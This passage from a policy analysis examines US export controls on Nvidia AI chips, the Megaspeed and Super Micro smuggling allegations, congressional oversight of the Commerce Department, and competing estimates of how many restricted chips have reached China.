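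As the minority party, Democrats generally cannot issue subpoenas or call hearings without Republican help, so most of their November letters had little force. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires Commerce to share export control information with a relevant committee if either its chairman or its senior minority member asks. Meeks and Warren used a statutory power of this kind in December 2025 to demand information about the H200 decision, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025).

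Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Wyden and Warren signed their letter to Nvidia as "incoming Chairs", which gives the company a good reason to answer it. Democrats will then be able to issue subpoenas if their letters go unanswered. Deutscher reports that Wyden has said they will examine the administration's role. They will also have more say over the budget increase the administration wants for BIS. If Lutnick or the White House resists, a court fight could take months or years.

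Parts of the House inquiry will also have to start again, because House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends and Moolenaar's China committee will continue only if the new House renews it. The Republicans who become the senior minority members of the relevant committees will gain the right to request Commerce's export control records under the 2018 law, so they can keep investigating Nvidia even if the new chairs switch their focus to Trump.

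## What commentators concluded: enforce the controls better, or relax them

Apart from the September news stories by Ferreira and Connor, *Covert Compute* drew little comment. Some of the policy analyses predate it, and the later ones dealt with Megaspeed or chip diversion in general. The analyses draw mainly on court filings, press investigations and the analysts' own data. The analysts agree that restricted chips reach China, but disagree about whether to enforce the controls better or relax them.

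### More staff and stricter rules

Chris McGuire, the export control specialist who criticised Megaspeed's blacklisting, makes the fullest case for tightening in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). He says the hearings pointed at the very least to "a massive compliance failure inside Nvidia" and illustrated the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies.

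He wants the government to require licences worldwide for large exports of AI chips to untrusted buyers and middlemen, and to stop Chinese companies in the United States from buying or leasing the chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026), his other proposals are heavier corporate liability, customer checks as strict as those in sanctions enforcement, and quarterly reports to Congress on the Commerce Department's licensing.

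McGuire sometimes claims more than the evidence supports. He writes that Huang claimed not to have known "that Megaspeed was diverting chips", which treats the diversion as settled. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was doing so, and Megaspeed denies it. But McGuire's proposals don't depend on whether the chips were diverted. A young company with little money could buy billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper, which is a gap in the rules even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

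His comparison with sanctions has some support elsewhere. Bong Young-shik, a professor at Yonsei University in Seoul, told the Korean broadcaster YTN that US officials were discussing whether to hold chip companies responsible for illegal exports under rules modelled on banking law. According to EconoTimes' *Yonsei professor says Nvidia case exposes US export control gap* (2026), he thinks the gap in US export controls could take years to close. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had complained in June that BIS's guidance on Chinese subsidiaries abroad put no new duty on chip producers to check for such buyers, and let companies that had bought chips without a licence keep running them until further notice (FDD, 2026).

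Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Stephen Henriques and Steven Tian (2026), in *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips*, set Megaspeed aside. They argue that Chinese procurement records and US prosecutions already prove diversion to the military, and that the Megaspeed scandal could distract investigators from this diversion. Their approach is close to C4ADS's own and has the advantage of not depending on unnamed officials.

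BIS looks small for the job. Its export control workforce must be around 540 people, since the 1,077 positions requested for 2027 would double it. They handle every controlled American product, from machine tools to software, in every country. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the conspirators sent at least $510 million in servers to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, more than the $450 million requested for BIS for all of 2027.

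The same case also suggests that extra inspectors may not be enough. Tian and his co-authors recount prosecutors' allegations that Super Micro's auditors visited a customer in Southeast Asia in August 2025 and found the servers apparently in place, but these were non-working dummies and the real ones had gone to China. When Commerce inspectors came later, the conspirators allegedly set up the dummies again and used a hair dryer to help swap the labels and serial-number stickers. BIS had enough staff to send someone to the right customer, but the inspectors needed a way to tell a working server from a dummy, such as switching it on and reading the serial numbers from the chips.

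A shortage of money also does not explain the 13-month pause in Entity List additions. If the department was unwilling to act, a larger budget would have made little difference.

### The case against the Commerce Department, and for it

The consumer group Public Citizen blames the Commerce Department's leadership. In the title of its *TIMELINE*, dated 1 December, it accuses Howard Lutnick's department of having "mishandled" the chip-smuggling scandal. The timeline starts with the nearly two years in which Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia technology. It is about Megaspeed and the department, not the C4ADS report.

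In an earlier report, Public Citizen examined the financial disclosures of about 110 senior Trump appointees at the Commerce Department and judged that 30 had significant conflicts of interest. It objected that lobbyists and executives now held posts where they could benefit former clients or employers. It also noted that regulators had imposed more than $39 million in penalties on Cantor Fitzgerald in 11 enforcement actions while Lutnick ran the firm.

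More than a quarter of the senior appointees is a large share, but a conflict of interest is only a reason to watch an official closely. To connect it with chip smuggling, Public Citizen would need to identify a case that a conflicted official delayed or dropped. Fines on a financial firm are not evidence of that.

Former and current insiders have made more specific allegations. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), published on 16 November, former officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick and alleged failures to act on evidence of smuggling. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), published on 3 December, one source said that cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI instead. If investigators did have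 to go around their own leadership, this is the most damaging charge yet against the department. However, it comes from anonymous sources, and case files would be much stronger evidence than interviews.

The Commerce Department has a reasonable defence on some points. David Peters, its assistant secretary for export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in February 2026 that the US was doing more to stop chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The administration then asked Congress for many more export control staff, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted cases dropped. By its own account, Commerce also opened the Megaspeed investigation, and it reportedly paused work only because the Justice Department asked it to.

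Republicans have praised it too, though some have since turned against it. In a December 2025 letter to Lutnick, described in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025), Moolenaar credited export controls with keeping China far behind in total computing power and thanked Commerce for "commendable action". That praise came in a passage about Huawei getting its main AI chip made in Taiwan and South Korea, so it is weak evidence about Nvidia smuggling.

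McGuire calls the November rule on Southeast Asia and rented computing a "positive step", but BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted it. On the evidence so far, Commerce can defend its intentions better than its speed. None of its explanations accounts for the long gap in Entity List additions.

### Huang's case for selling under licence

Jensen Huang argues that the controls harm the United States even where they work, because they leave the Chinese market to Huawei. Without American competition there, he says, Huawei can grow, improve its technology and set standards that other countries then adopt. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said in his prepared remarks for the House, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He doesn't argue that smuggling makes the controls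 pointless, and until December he would hardly admit that it happened.

He does not want to sell China everything. In his Senate statement, he said America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. But he also said the country benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. In December 2025, according to The Next Web, he told reporters that "we should offer the most competitive chips we can to the Chinese market".

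Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the opposite view. In July he said the US should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and his company called for stronger action against smuggling. Both men have money at stake. Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want the chips.

The comparison with 5G is weaker than it sounds. Huawei could make mobile network equipment in large volumes and had no big American competitor. In AI chips, Nvidia leads and Huawei struggles to produce enough. An earlier Council on Foreign Relations analysis, which favours keeping the controls, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would provide only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2%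 in 2027 because Nvidia's is growing faster.

Huang's argument also has trouble with the behaviour of the Chinese government. If American controls were what protected Huawei, then licensing the H200 should have opened the market. It has opened only a little:

- Trump announced the policy in December 2025. Senators complained in a letter to Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee (2025)) that he did so hours after the Justice Department announced a crackdown on a network smuggling the same chips.
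- Peters said in February that Nvidia had sold none to China. Lutnick testified in April that none had gone there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026).
- The first licensed H200s reached the mainland in August, after Beijing approved the imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allowance is understood to be up to 100,000 chips per company, but most of them must stay outside the mainland. (That is far above the 75,000 reported for ten companies together, unless the earlier figure was also per company.)
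- By 11 November about 40,000 had entered mainland China, by the estimate of the researcher Erich Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200 products its licences covered. H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. So Beijing is protecting Huawei's market by its own choice, and Washington can't undo that by issuing more licences. Huang could reply that Beijing became protective because the US had cut it off. That may be right, but selling H200s now won't reverse it. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded in February that the sales would help Chinese developers make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term, but wouldn't achieve the policy's stated aim.

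Licensed sales need enforcement too. Under the January rules, sellers must have safeguards to keep blacklisted and military users from accessing the chips remotely. In a March letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators argued that if Nvidia could not catch customers in Southeast Asia diverting chips, it was "extremely implausible" that it could police chips shipped directly to China. That seems right. Smuggled H200s are also harder to recognise once some H200s in the country are legal. When Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s in October from a little-known supplier, they could have been either smuggled or sold under licence.

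### What smuggling costs the buyer

A cruder argument for relaxing the controls is that so many chips get past them that they achieve nothing. Huang came close to making this argument in May, when he said that China had "all the chips they need" despite the bans, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (2026).

The number of smuggled chips cannot settle this alone. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, which sounds like failure. The relevant comparison, though, is with what China would have bought if nobody had stopped it. In early 2025, the Institute for Progress reported, three Chinese companies had orders for more than $16 billion of H20s, a chip with roughly 15% of an H100's processing score. At $30,000 each, the same money would have bought about 530,000 H100s. So one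 round of orders from three companies, spent on full-strength chips, would have come close to Epoch AI's median for everything smuggled into China through 2025. (Nvidia might not have had that many to sell, in which case some would have come out of American orders.)

Prices are another test. If smuggling were easy, a smuggled chip would cost about as much in Shenzhen as in California.

| What the buyer got | When | Price | What to compare it with |
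|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled racks of servers | 2025 | 50% above US prices | The same budget buys a third fewer chips |
| Licensed H200s | From August 2026 | Includes a 25% US tariff | A fifth fewer, if the buyer bears the whole tariff |
| Two H200s, bought by Northwestern Polytechnical | October 2026 | About $61,500 each | Twice the average in C4ADS's university purchases, which included older chips |
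| Eight H200s, rented by the same university for seven months | January 2026 | About $1.50 per chip per hour | Less than many American cloud companies charged in 2025 |
| One black-market B300 rack | November 2026 | $2.8 million | Up sharply |

*Trump Administration Weakens "Aggressive" Export Controls and Threatens National Security* gives the 50% markup, and Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, gives the price of the B300, a Blackwell chip. Most of these figures suggest that the controls hurt, but the rental contract does not fit that pattern. AsiaOne, carrying a Reuters report, puts the contract's value at 441,700 yuan, or about $62,000, and the hourly figure assumes that the university could use the server day and night. At that rate, a blacklisted university was not paying much of a premium. Peters said the following month that Nvidia had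 sold no H200s to China, so if the server was in China, the chips had almost certainly arrived illegally.

Delay is harder to measure, but the age of the chips gives some idea of it. In April 2026, another institute at the same university bought computing time on at least 24 A100s, a chip from 2020. Relying on them would severely handicap a developer competing with OpenAI, but they work well for the structural and fluid-flow simulations the university wanted to run.

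Buyers of smuggled chips also get no support from Nvidia, and the company has cited this as a reason to doubt that anyone would build a data centre from them. This is less of an obstacle than Nvidia suggests. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops in China salvaging parts from dead boards and modifying banned GPUs by hand. Such shops can keep a laboratory running, but it would be harder to support a cluster of 50,000 chips, where a few fail every day.

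Whether the controls work therefore depends a good deal on their purpose. They seem to be limiting China's total computing power, though expensively and with large leaks, but they are failing to keep American chips from weapons researchers. Costello reached much the same conclusion from military purchasing records, finding shortages and friction but continued access. No plausible increase in BIS's budget would stop a university from finding 24 old chips for a contract worth about $53,000, but that is a poor reason to sell China hundreds of thousands of new ones.

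### The chips China gets legally

Some critics think Washington pays too much attention to smugglers. In August, a month before the C4ADS report, BIS was already mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice. Catching every smuggler would not stop Chinese companies from building leading models if they can do so with rented chips.

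Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, point to a stranger gap, which lets a Chinese company legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. Their paper is about diversion and the November rules. They also regard large-scale smuggling as undeniable, so they don't treat the legal routes as a reason to ignore the illegal ones.

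The claim that smuggling is a distraction from licensed H200 sales was wrong in 2026, since Grunewald's figure of 40,000 licensed chips is a small fraction of any serious estimate of the number smuggled. It is a good argument about 2027, because the licences could matter far more if Beijing let companies import their full allowance. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis warned that H200 exports could significantly erode the American lead.

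The claim is stronger for rented computing. Grunewald estimates that rented computing and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, but the two overlap. Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, the chips it rents were smuggled, and a rule about data centres in Malaysia would not apply to them.

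The November rule on exports and rentals has had quick effects. Nanos and his co-authors cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had put loans on hold. Downing reports that Nvidia had already begun to restrict rentals by requiring its overseas cloud partners to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese, while black-market prices were surging. Chinese developers who can no longer rent chips in Johor have more reason to buy from smugglers, so closing the legal route without better enforcement would probably shift some demand to smuggling.

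## How many restricted chips reach China

Nvidia and its critics disagree about the size of the smuggling trade partly because they compare it with different totals. In April 2024, when Reuters found restricted chips in Chinese tenders, Nvidia replied that they were "a negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide". Two years later the research group Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power but only about 3% of the world's. Both claims can be true because China had so few other chips that a small share of the world's computing power was a large share of its own.

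Jensen Huang's concession in December 2026 did not establish how many restricted chips reach China, because it could be true whether the number is small or large. Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath*, writes that Huang admitted Nvidia itself had smuggled chips, but Huang did not admit this.

### How Epoch AI made its estimate

Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by how many 8-bit operations it can do per second relative to an Nvidia H100. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, counts as about 2.5. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China by the end of 2025, so it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

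Epoch AI estimated the number of restricted chips smuggled into China in two ways, by counting chips diverted from the legal supply chain and by counting chips resold to buyers in China. The two counts should roughly agree because every smuggled chip goes through both steps.

It listed 12 alleged diversion cases from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases range from a college student with six A100s to the Super Micro case, with about 80,000 chips. Together they total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of that.

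Epoch AI then adjusted the total in three steps:

1. It discounted the two big cases. Of the $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers, prosecutors say explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of them did. For Megaspeed, it assumed anything from none to 50,000 chips.
2. It allowed for false or exaggerated allegations, by assuming that about 80% of what remained was accurate.
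3. It divided the result by the share of smuggling that comes to light. It put that share at 25%, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. (A footnote gives the upper end as 60%.)

A rough version of the calculation uses the middle value at each step. The 282,000 falls to about 190,000 after the first step and about 150,000 after the second. If that is a quarter of the true total, the total is about 610,000. Epoch AI instead ran a simulation that drew random values from each range and got a median of about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

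Nearly all the width of that range comes from the third step, the assumed detection rate. The rough calculation gives 190,000 with a rate of 80% and 1.5 million with a rate of 10%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI used tax evasion and corporate fraud as guides, putting their detection rates at 25% and 33%. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals. Comparing chip smuggling with other crimes is sensible, but it is still an analogy, and the final figure is inversely proportional to the rate chosen.

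The resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then scaled the result up, assuming that about 18% of smuggled chips never pass through the open grey market. This gave a median of 700,000.

The evidence about vendors comes mostly from what they told reporters. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, and a vendor told The New York Times about a single order of 2,000 chips. Sellers like these may exaggerate, and several brokers can advertise the same server. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 online listings that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS (2025) called these data "patchy and likely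 unreliable".

Epoch AI averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to diversion, to get its published median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower limit looks too high. It is above the lower limits of both estimates that went into it (180,000 and 230,000), because averaging lets an error in one cancel an error in the other. That works only if the errors are unrelated, but five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence. A lower limit of about 200,000 would be safer.

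Epoch AI calculated that the publicly alleged cases, at nearly 300,000, equalled about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies that this legal and domestic supply was about 1.2 million. Adding the median of 660,000 makes smuggled chips 35% of China's total computing power. The share would be 19% at the lower limit and 57% at the upper limit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher total, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, because it also counts rented computing. The median would be about 24% of that total.

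### The median in dollars

Two of Epoch AI's cases include a price for H100s, and in both it is $25,000 each (5,600 for $140 million and 10,000 for $250 million). At that price, the median of 660,000 is worth $16.5 billion, and the published range is worth about $7 billion to $40 billion.

Blackwell chips cost less for the same computing power, and Epoch AI thinks they made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. The Super Micro and Megaspeed hardware works out at $15,000 to $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At $15,000, the median estimate is worth about $10 billion, and the more cautious lower limit of 200,000 H100-equivalents is worth $3 billion. These are manufacturers' prices, and buyers in China may pay 50% more or even double. So if Epoch AI's method is even roughly right, "billions" is a fair description of the trade as a whole.

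The method relies heavily on two cases that no court has decided. Megaspeed is on the list because Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips it had reportedly imported, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for. According to Grunewald, two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Huang has said Nvidia "counted every one". But Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found in those warehouses, and its general counsel has testified that his team did not physically verify every GPU. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

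If Nvidia is right and Megaspeed diverted nothing, the rough diversion total falls from 610,000 to about 430,000. If, in addition, only the $510 million of Super Micro servers reached China, it falls to about 190,000. That would still be worth roughly $3 billion to $5 billion and make up about one-seventh of China's computing power. The total would be very small only if the authorities and the press had also found most of the smuggling already. With a detection rate of 80%, it would be about 60,000, or less than 5% of China's computing power. That is possible, but every uncertain assumption would have to favour a low total.

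Some newer allegations point the other way. According to Grunewald, The Information cited two people who know the former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang as saying that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be about half the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate (466,000 before conversion to H100-equivalents). The figure comes from unnamed sources, and its overlap with Megaspeed's purchases is not publicly known, so adding it to the other cases would be a mistake.

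### What trade statistics add

Other researchers have produced similar totals, but not independently. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) presents Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's estimate for 2024. ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria used their figure as the starting point for his own, and Epoch AI built its resale model on their work. An error in how Grunewald and Fist counted vendors could therefore affect all three estimates.

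Customs records are a better check because they don't depend on anyone being caught. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published by Epoch AI on 17 September 2026, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is about 240 times the value of the shipments that C4ADS found.

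Smuggling would produce such a gap. A trader who sends AI servers out of Malaysia has a reason to lie to Malaysian customs, which has required permits for American AI chips since 2025. The buyer has much less reason to lie on arrival, because selling these chips is legal in China. In June 2026 Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 AI servers falsely declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a later shipment declared as electric components. That shipment was worth nearly as much as all 50 shipments C4ADS identified, and a search of trade records for Nvidia servers would have missed it.

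Part of the gap has innocent explanations. China records where goods were made, whereas exporting countries record where they send goods. If a factory in Malaysia assembles a server and a dealer ships it through Singapore, China may list it as Malaysian even though Malaysia never recorded an export to China. Customs codes for servers also cover ordinary machines that anyone may legally sell to China.

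Nanos and colleagues try to avoid the second problem by looking at prices. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia average between $350,000 and $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost. They estimate the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Licensed H200s could explain only about $1 billion of that, at $25,000 each for the roughly 40,000 that Grunewald thinks have entered the mainland. They emphasize that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does, but they also explain that the two governments count different things, so that figure proves little by itself.

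They also say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. Grunewald notes that the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers would need over 100 megawatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power up to about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. This figure is above Epoch AI's upper limit, but it covers most of an additional year and comes from a private model that outsiders can't check.

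| Source | What it covers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Smuggling in 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggling to the end of 2025 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Smuggling to the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Juniewicz | Unexplained server trade through Malaysia, 2024 and 2025 | 130,000 to 210,000, if all of it was AI servers at $15,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent |
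| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted chips in China by late 2026 | Up to about 2.1 million, converted from 1.5 gigawatts |

The Malaysian figure is the most useful for judging the others. If even half of that gap is smuggling, one transit country accounts for at least 65,000 H100-equivalents, and the trade also runs through Thailand, Vietnam and probably the United States. That makes totals below about 100,000 hard to believe, but the Malaysian figure doesn't help much in choosing between 300,000 and a million.

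A broader estimate is consistent with the middle of Epoch AI's range. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where the world's AI chips had gone since 2022, and its *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share at about 10%, including chips China makes itself. The April figures imply 8 or 9%. Both estimates come from Epoch AI and they cover different dates, but a very large hidden stock in China should have made them differ more.

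### What purchasing records show

Chinese purchasing records are very good evidence of who uses restricted chips. They are poor evidence of how many there are.

*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) reports the largest search. Costello, a former White House cyber official, found A100s, H100s, A800s and H800s in WireScreen's 3,800 records. The buyers included operational army units and cyber warfare bodies. Many notices on official military purchasing sites openly named the Nvidia products, while others described servers containing American chips as "domestic". Buyers also turned increasingly to shell companies and firms that rent out computing power.

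The 3,800 figure is a count of records, not chips. If every record represented a server with eight A100s, the total would be about 30,000 chips, equivalent to fewer than 10,000 H100s, or 1.5% of Epoch AI's median estimate. If that estimate is even roughly right, most smuggled chips went to buyers who never appear in such records. That is plausible because China's big AI developers are private companies and don't have to publish tenders.

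Reuters worked on a smaller scale, reviewing 26 purchasing and corporate records from 2026. According to its report, which AsiaOne carried on 11 November, the records show that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s for its management school. Reuters could find no contact details for the seller, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology. The university, which the US blacklisted in 2001 over alleged work on missile proliferation, also rented access to Nvidia chips through five contracts. The rentals Reuters describes total at least 56 chips, far more than the university bought. Two of the contracts gave its cybersecurity school access to eight H200s each for fine-tuning AI models.

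In 2024, Nvidia responded to some findings of this kind by telling Reuters that the tenders specified products that had been widely available before the restrictions. That may well be true of A100s, but not of H200s, which have needed a licence for China from the start. Rental contracts pose a different problem because the records contain little information about where the chips came from.

According to a CNN report of 19 November, quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026), at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years. Two of them, both known for their military ties, had done so in the previous few months. Yang (2026) gives the same findings in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. One of the two recent buyers may be Northwestern Polytechnical, so adding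 the November reports together could count it twice.

A tender is weaker evidence than a purchase, since it shows only that someone wanted the chips. Bloomberg identified more than 25 universities and laboratories with military links that were using or seeking older Nvidia chips, in records going back to 2011, long before any controls. It could not tell whether the schools had gained access. Reuters found Super Micro servers at four universities, but tenders from two more had no clear outcome, according to *Chinese Military-Linked Universities Bought Super Micro Servers with Banned Nvidia A100 Chips*.

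Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese AI models. The developers must have had access to Blackwells somewhere, but they could have rented them legally in Malaysia.

### Culper Research's 20%

The highest figure comes from Culper Research, which alleged in May 2026 that more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in the year to January 2026 came from Chinese demand, although Nvidia had said that its computing business in China fell to zero after the restrictions of April 2025. Culper has a financial interest in the figure because it is a short seller and profits if Nvidia's share price falls.

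Nvidia's revenue had been about $131 billion the year before and was growing fast, so 20% would probably be well over $20 billion in a single year. That is more than the dollar value of Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. But the two figures measure different things because Culper's share, as Benzinga describes it, includes both illegal diversion and sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries, whose chips may never leave the region.

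Culper's motive is a reason to check its claims, and some can be checked. It said that Megaspeed's balance sheet grew from $33 million to $3 billion in a year, with $2.9 billion of that in "refundable deposits" from unnamed sources, which company accounts could confirm. It also said that Alibaba was secretly financing the company. According to Grunewald, the Financial Times has since reported that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. But financing doesn't show where the chips are, and the 20% remains an allegation. Investors weren't alarmed, and Nvidia's shares rose 2.66% that Wednesday to their highest price in a year.

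### What would narrow the range

Nvidia could resolve much of the Megaspeed question by publishing how many chips it found in the extra warehouses, along with serial numbers that officials could check against its shipping records. If it found 50,000, Epoch AI could drop Megaspeed, the second-largest case, from its list. The Super Micro prosecution may also help resolve the largest case, since a trial would probably produce evidence on how much of the $2.5 billion in servers went on to China.

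Neither would reveal the detection rate, which matters most. More indictments wouldn't either, because they cover only the people investigators caught. Commerce could best measure the rate by inspecting a random sample of large shipments to Southeast Asia, including those to customers nobody suspects. If inspectors could not find the servers from 10 of 100 shipments, about a tenth of the trade would be missing, give or take six percentage points. Comparing that with the known cases would show roughly how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Ordinary end-use checks can't provide this estimate, because officials tend to choose sites that already look suspicious.

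Malaysia could match its export declarations with Chinese arrival records, shipment by shipment, to separate false labels from differences in how the two countries count. For chips already in use, ChinaTalk argues for something like the "know your customer" rules that banks follow, because without them the US government cannot know how China is using its computing power. Such rules would mostly reveal who rents chips from companies that obey US law, and would reveal much less about a server that has already reached a reseller in Shenzhen.

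## Who could have stopped the sales to Megaspeed, in Washington and in Singapore

Several parties could have made it harder for Megaspeed to buy chips, though most have since blamed someone else. The Commerce Department had the most power. It could have required licences for sales to the company at any time after it opened its investigation in 2024. Nvidia could have refused to sell, other US departments could have pushed to blacklist Megaspeed, and Singapore could have brought charges over false paperwork.

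### What happened, and who says so

The main American document is the Commerce and Justice Departments' joint statement of 16 November 2026. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs gave its account in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), published four days earlier. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, added dates under oath on 2 December. Almost everything about why the American case slowed down comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

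| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| Late 2024 | US officials checked Megaspeed's shipments and sought records about it | Teter's testimony |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation | Singapore's statement |
| May 2025 | Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
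| 24 June 2025 | BIS agents checked Megaspeed; Singapore police impounded its chief executive's passport | Both governments' statements |
| June or October 2025 | Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement (June); Teter's testimony (October) |
| 7 July 2025 | Singapore asked the US for help | Singapore's statement |
| August 2025 | Teter emailed the BIS agents on the case, who declined to meet him | Unnamed sources; Teter confirms that he contacted BIS |
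| After the June check | Justice took the lead | Joint statement, which gives no date |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce paused its work at Justice's request | Unnamed sources |
| 26 February 2026 | Singapore returned the passport, and the former chief executive left | Singapore's statement |
| 5 November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Lutnick over Megaspeed | Unnamed sources |
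| 23 November 2026 | BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List | Published rule |

The records request of late 2024 became public only in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that it came months before the much broader request of May 2025. Nvidia's claim that nobody formally warned it can still be true, because a request for records is not an order to stop selling. But Nvidia apparently kept selling to Megaspeed after it had reason to examine the company closely, about half a year earlier than the joint statement suggests.

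### What an earlier licence requirement would have stopped

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed kept importing after Nvidia said it had cut the company off. At Megaspeed's average of almost $34,000 a unit, $787 million is about 23,000 units.

This does not prove that Nvidia ignored its own block. Server makers may have supplied the machines from stock or earlier orders, and Teter has said Nvidia may not have told them about the block. Some of the imports may also have been ordinary sales made before the block, if Bloomberg counted from June, the start date Nvidia was giving in November, and the block began in October, as Teter says.

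An Entity List entry would have covered the server makers as well as Nvidia, so the $787 million is the best public estimate of what Commerce could have prevented by listing Megaspeed in June 2025. That is about 17% of the $4.6 billion that Megaspeed reportedly imported from 2022 to 2025, so most of the hardware had probably arrived by the time BIS agents visited that month.

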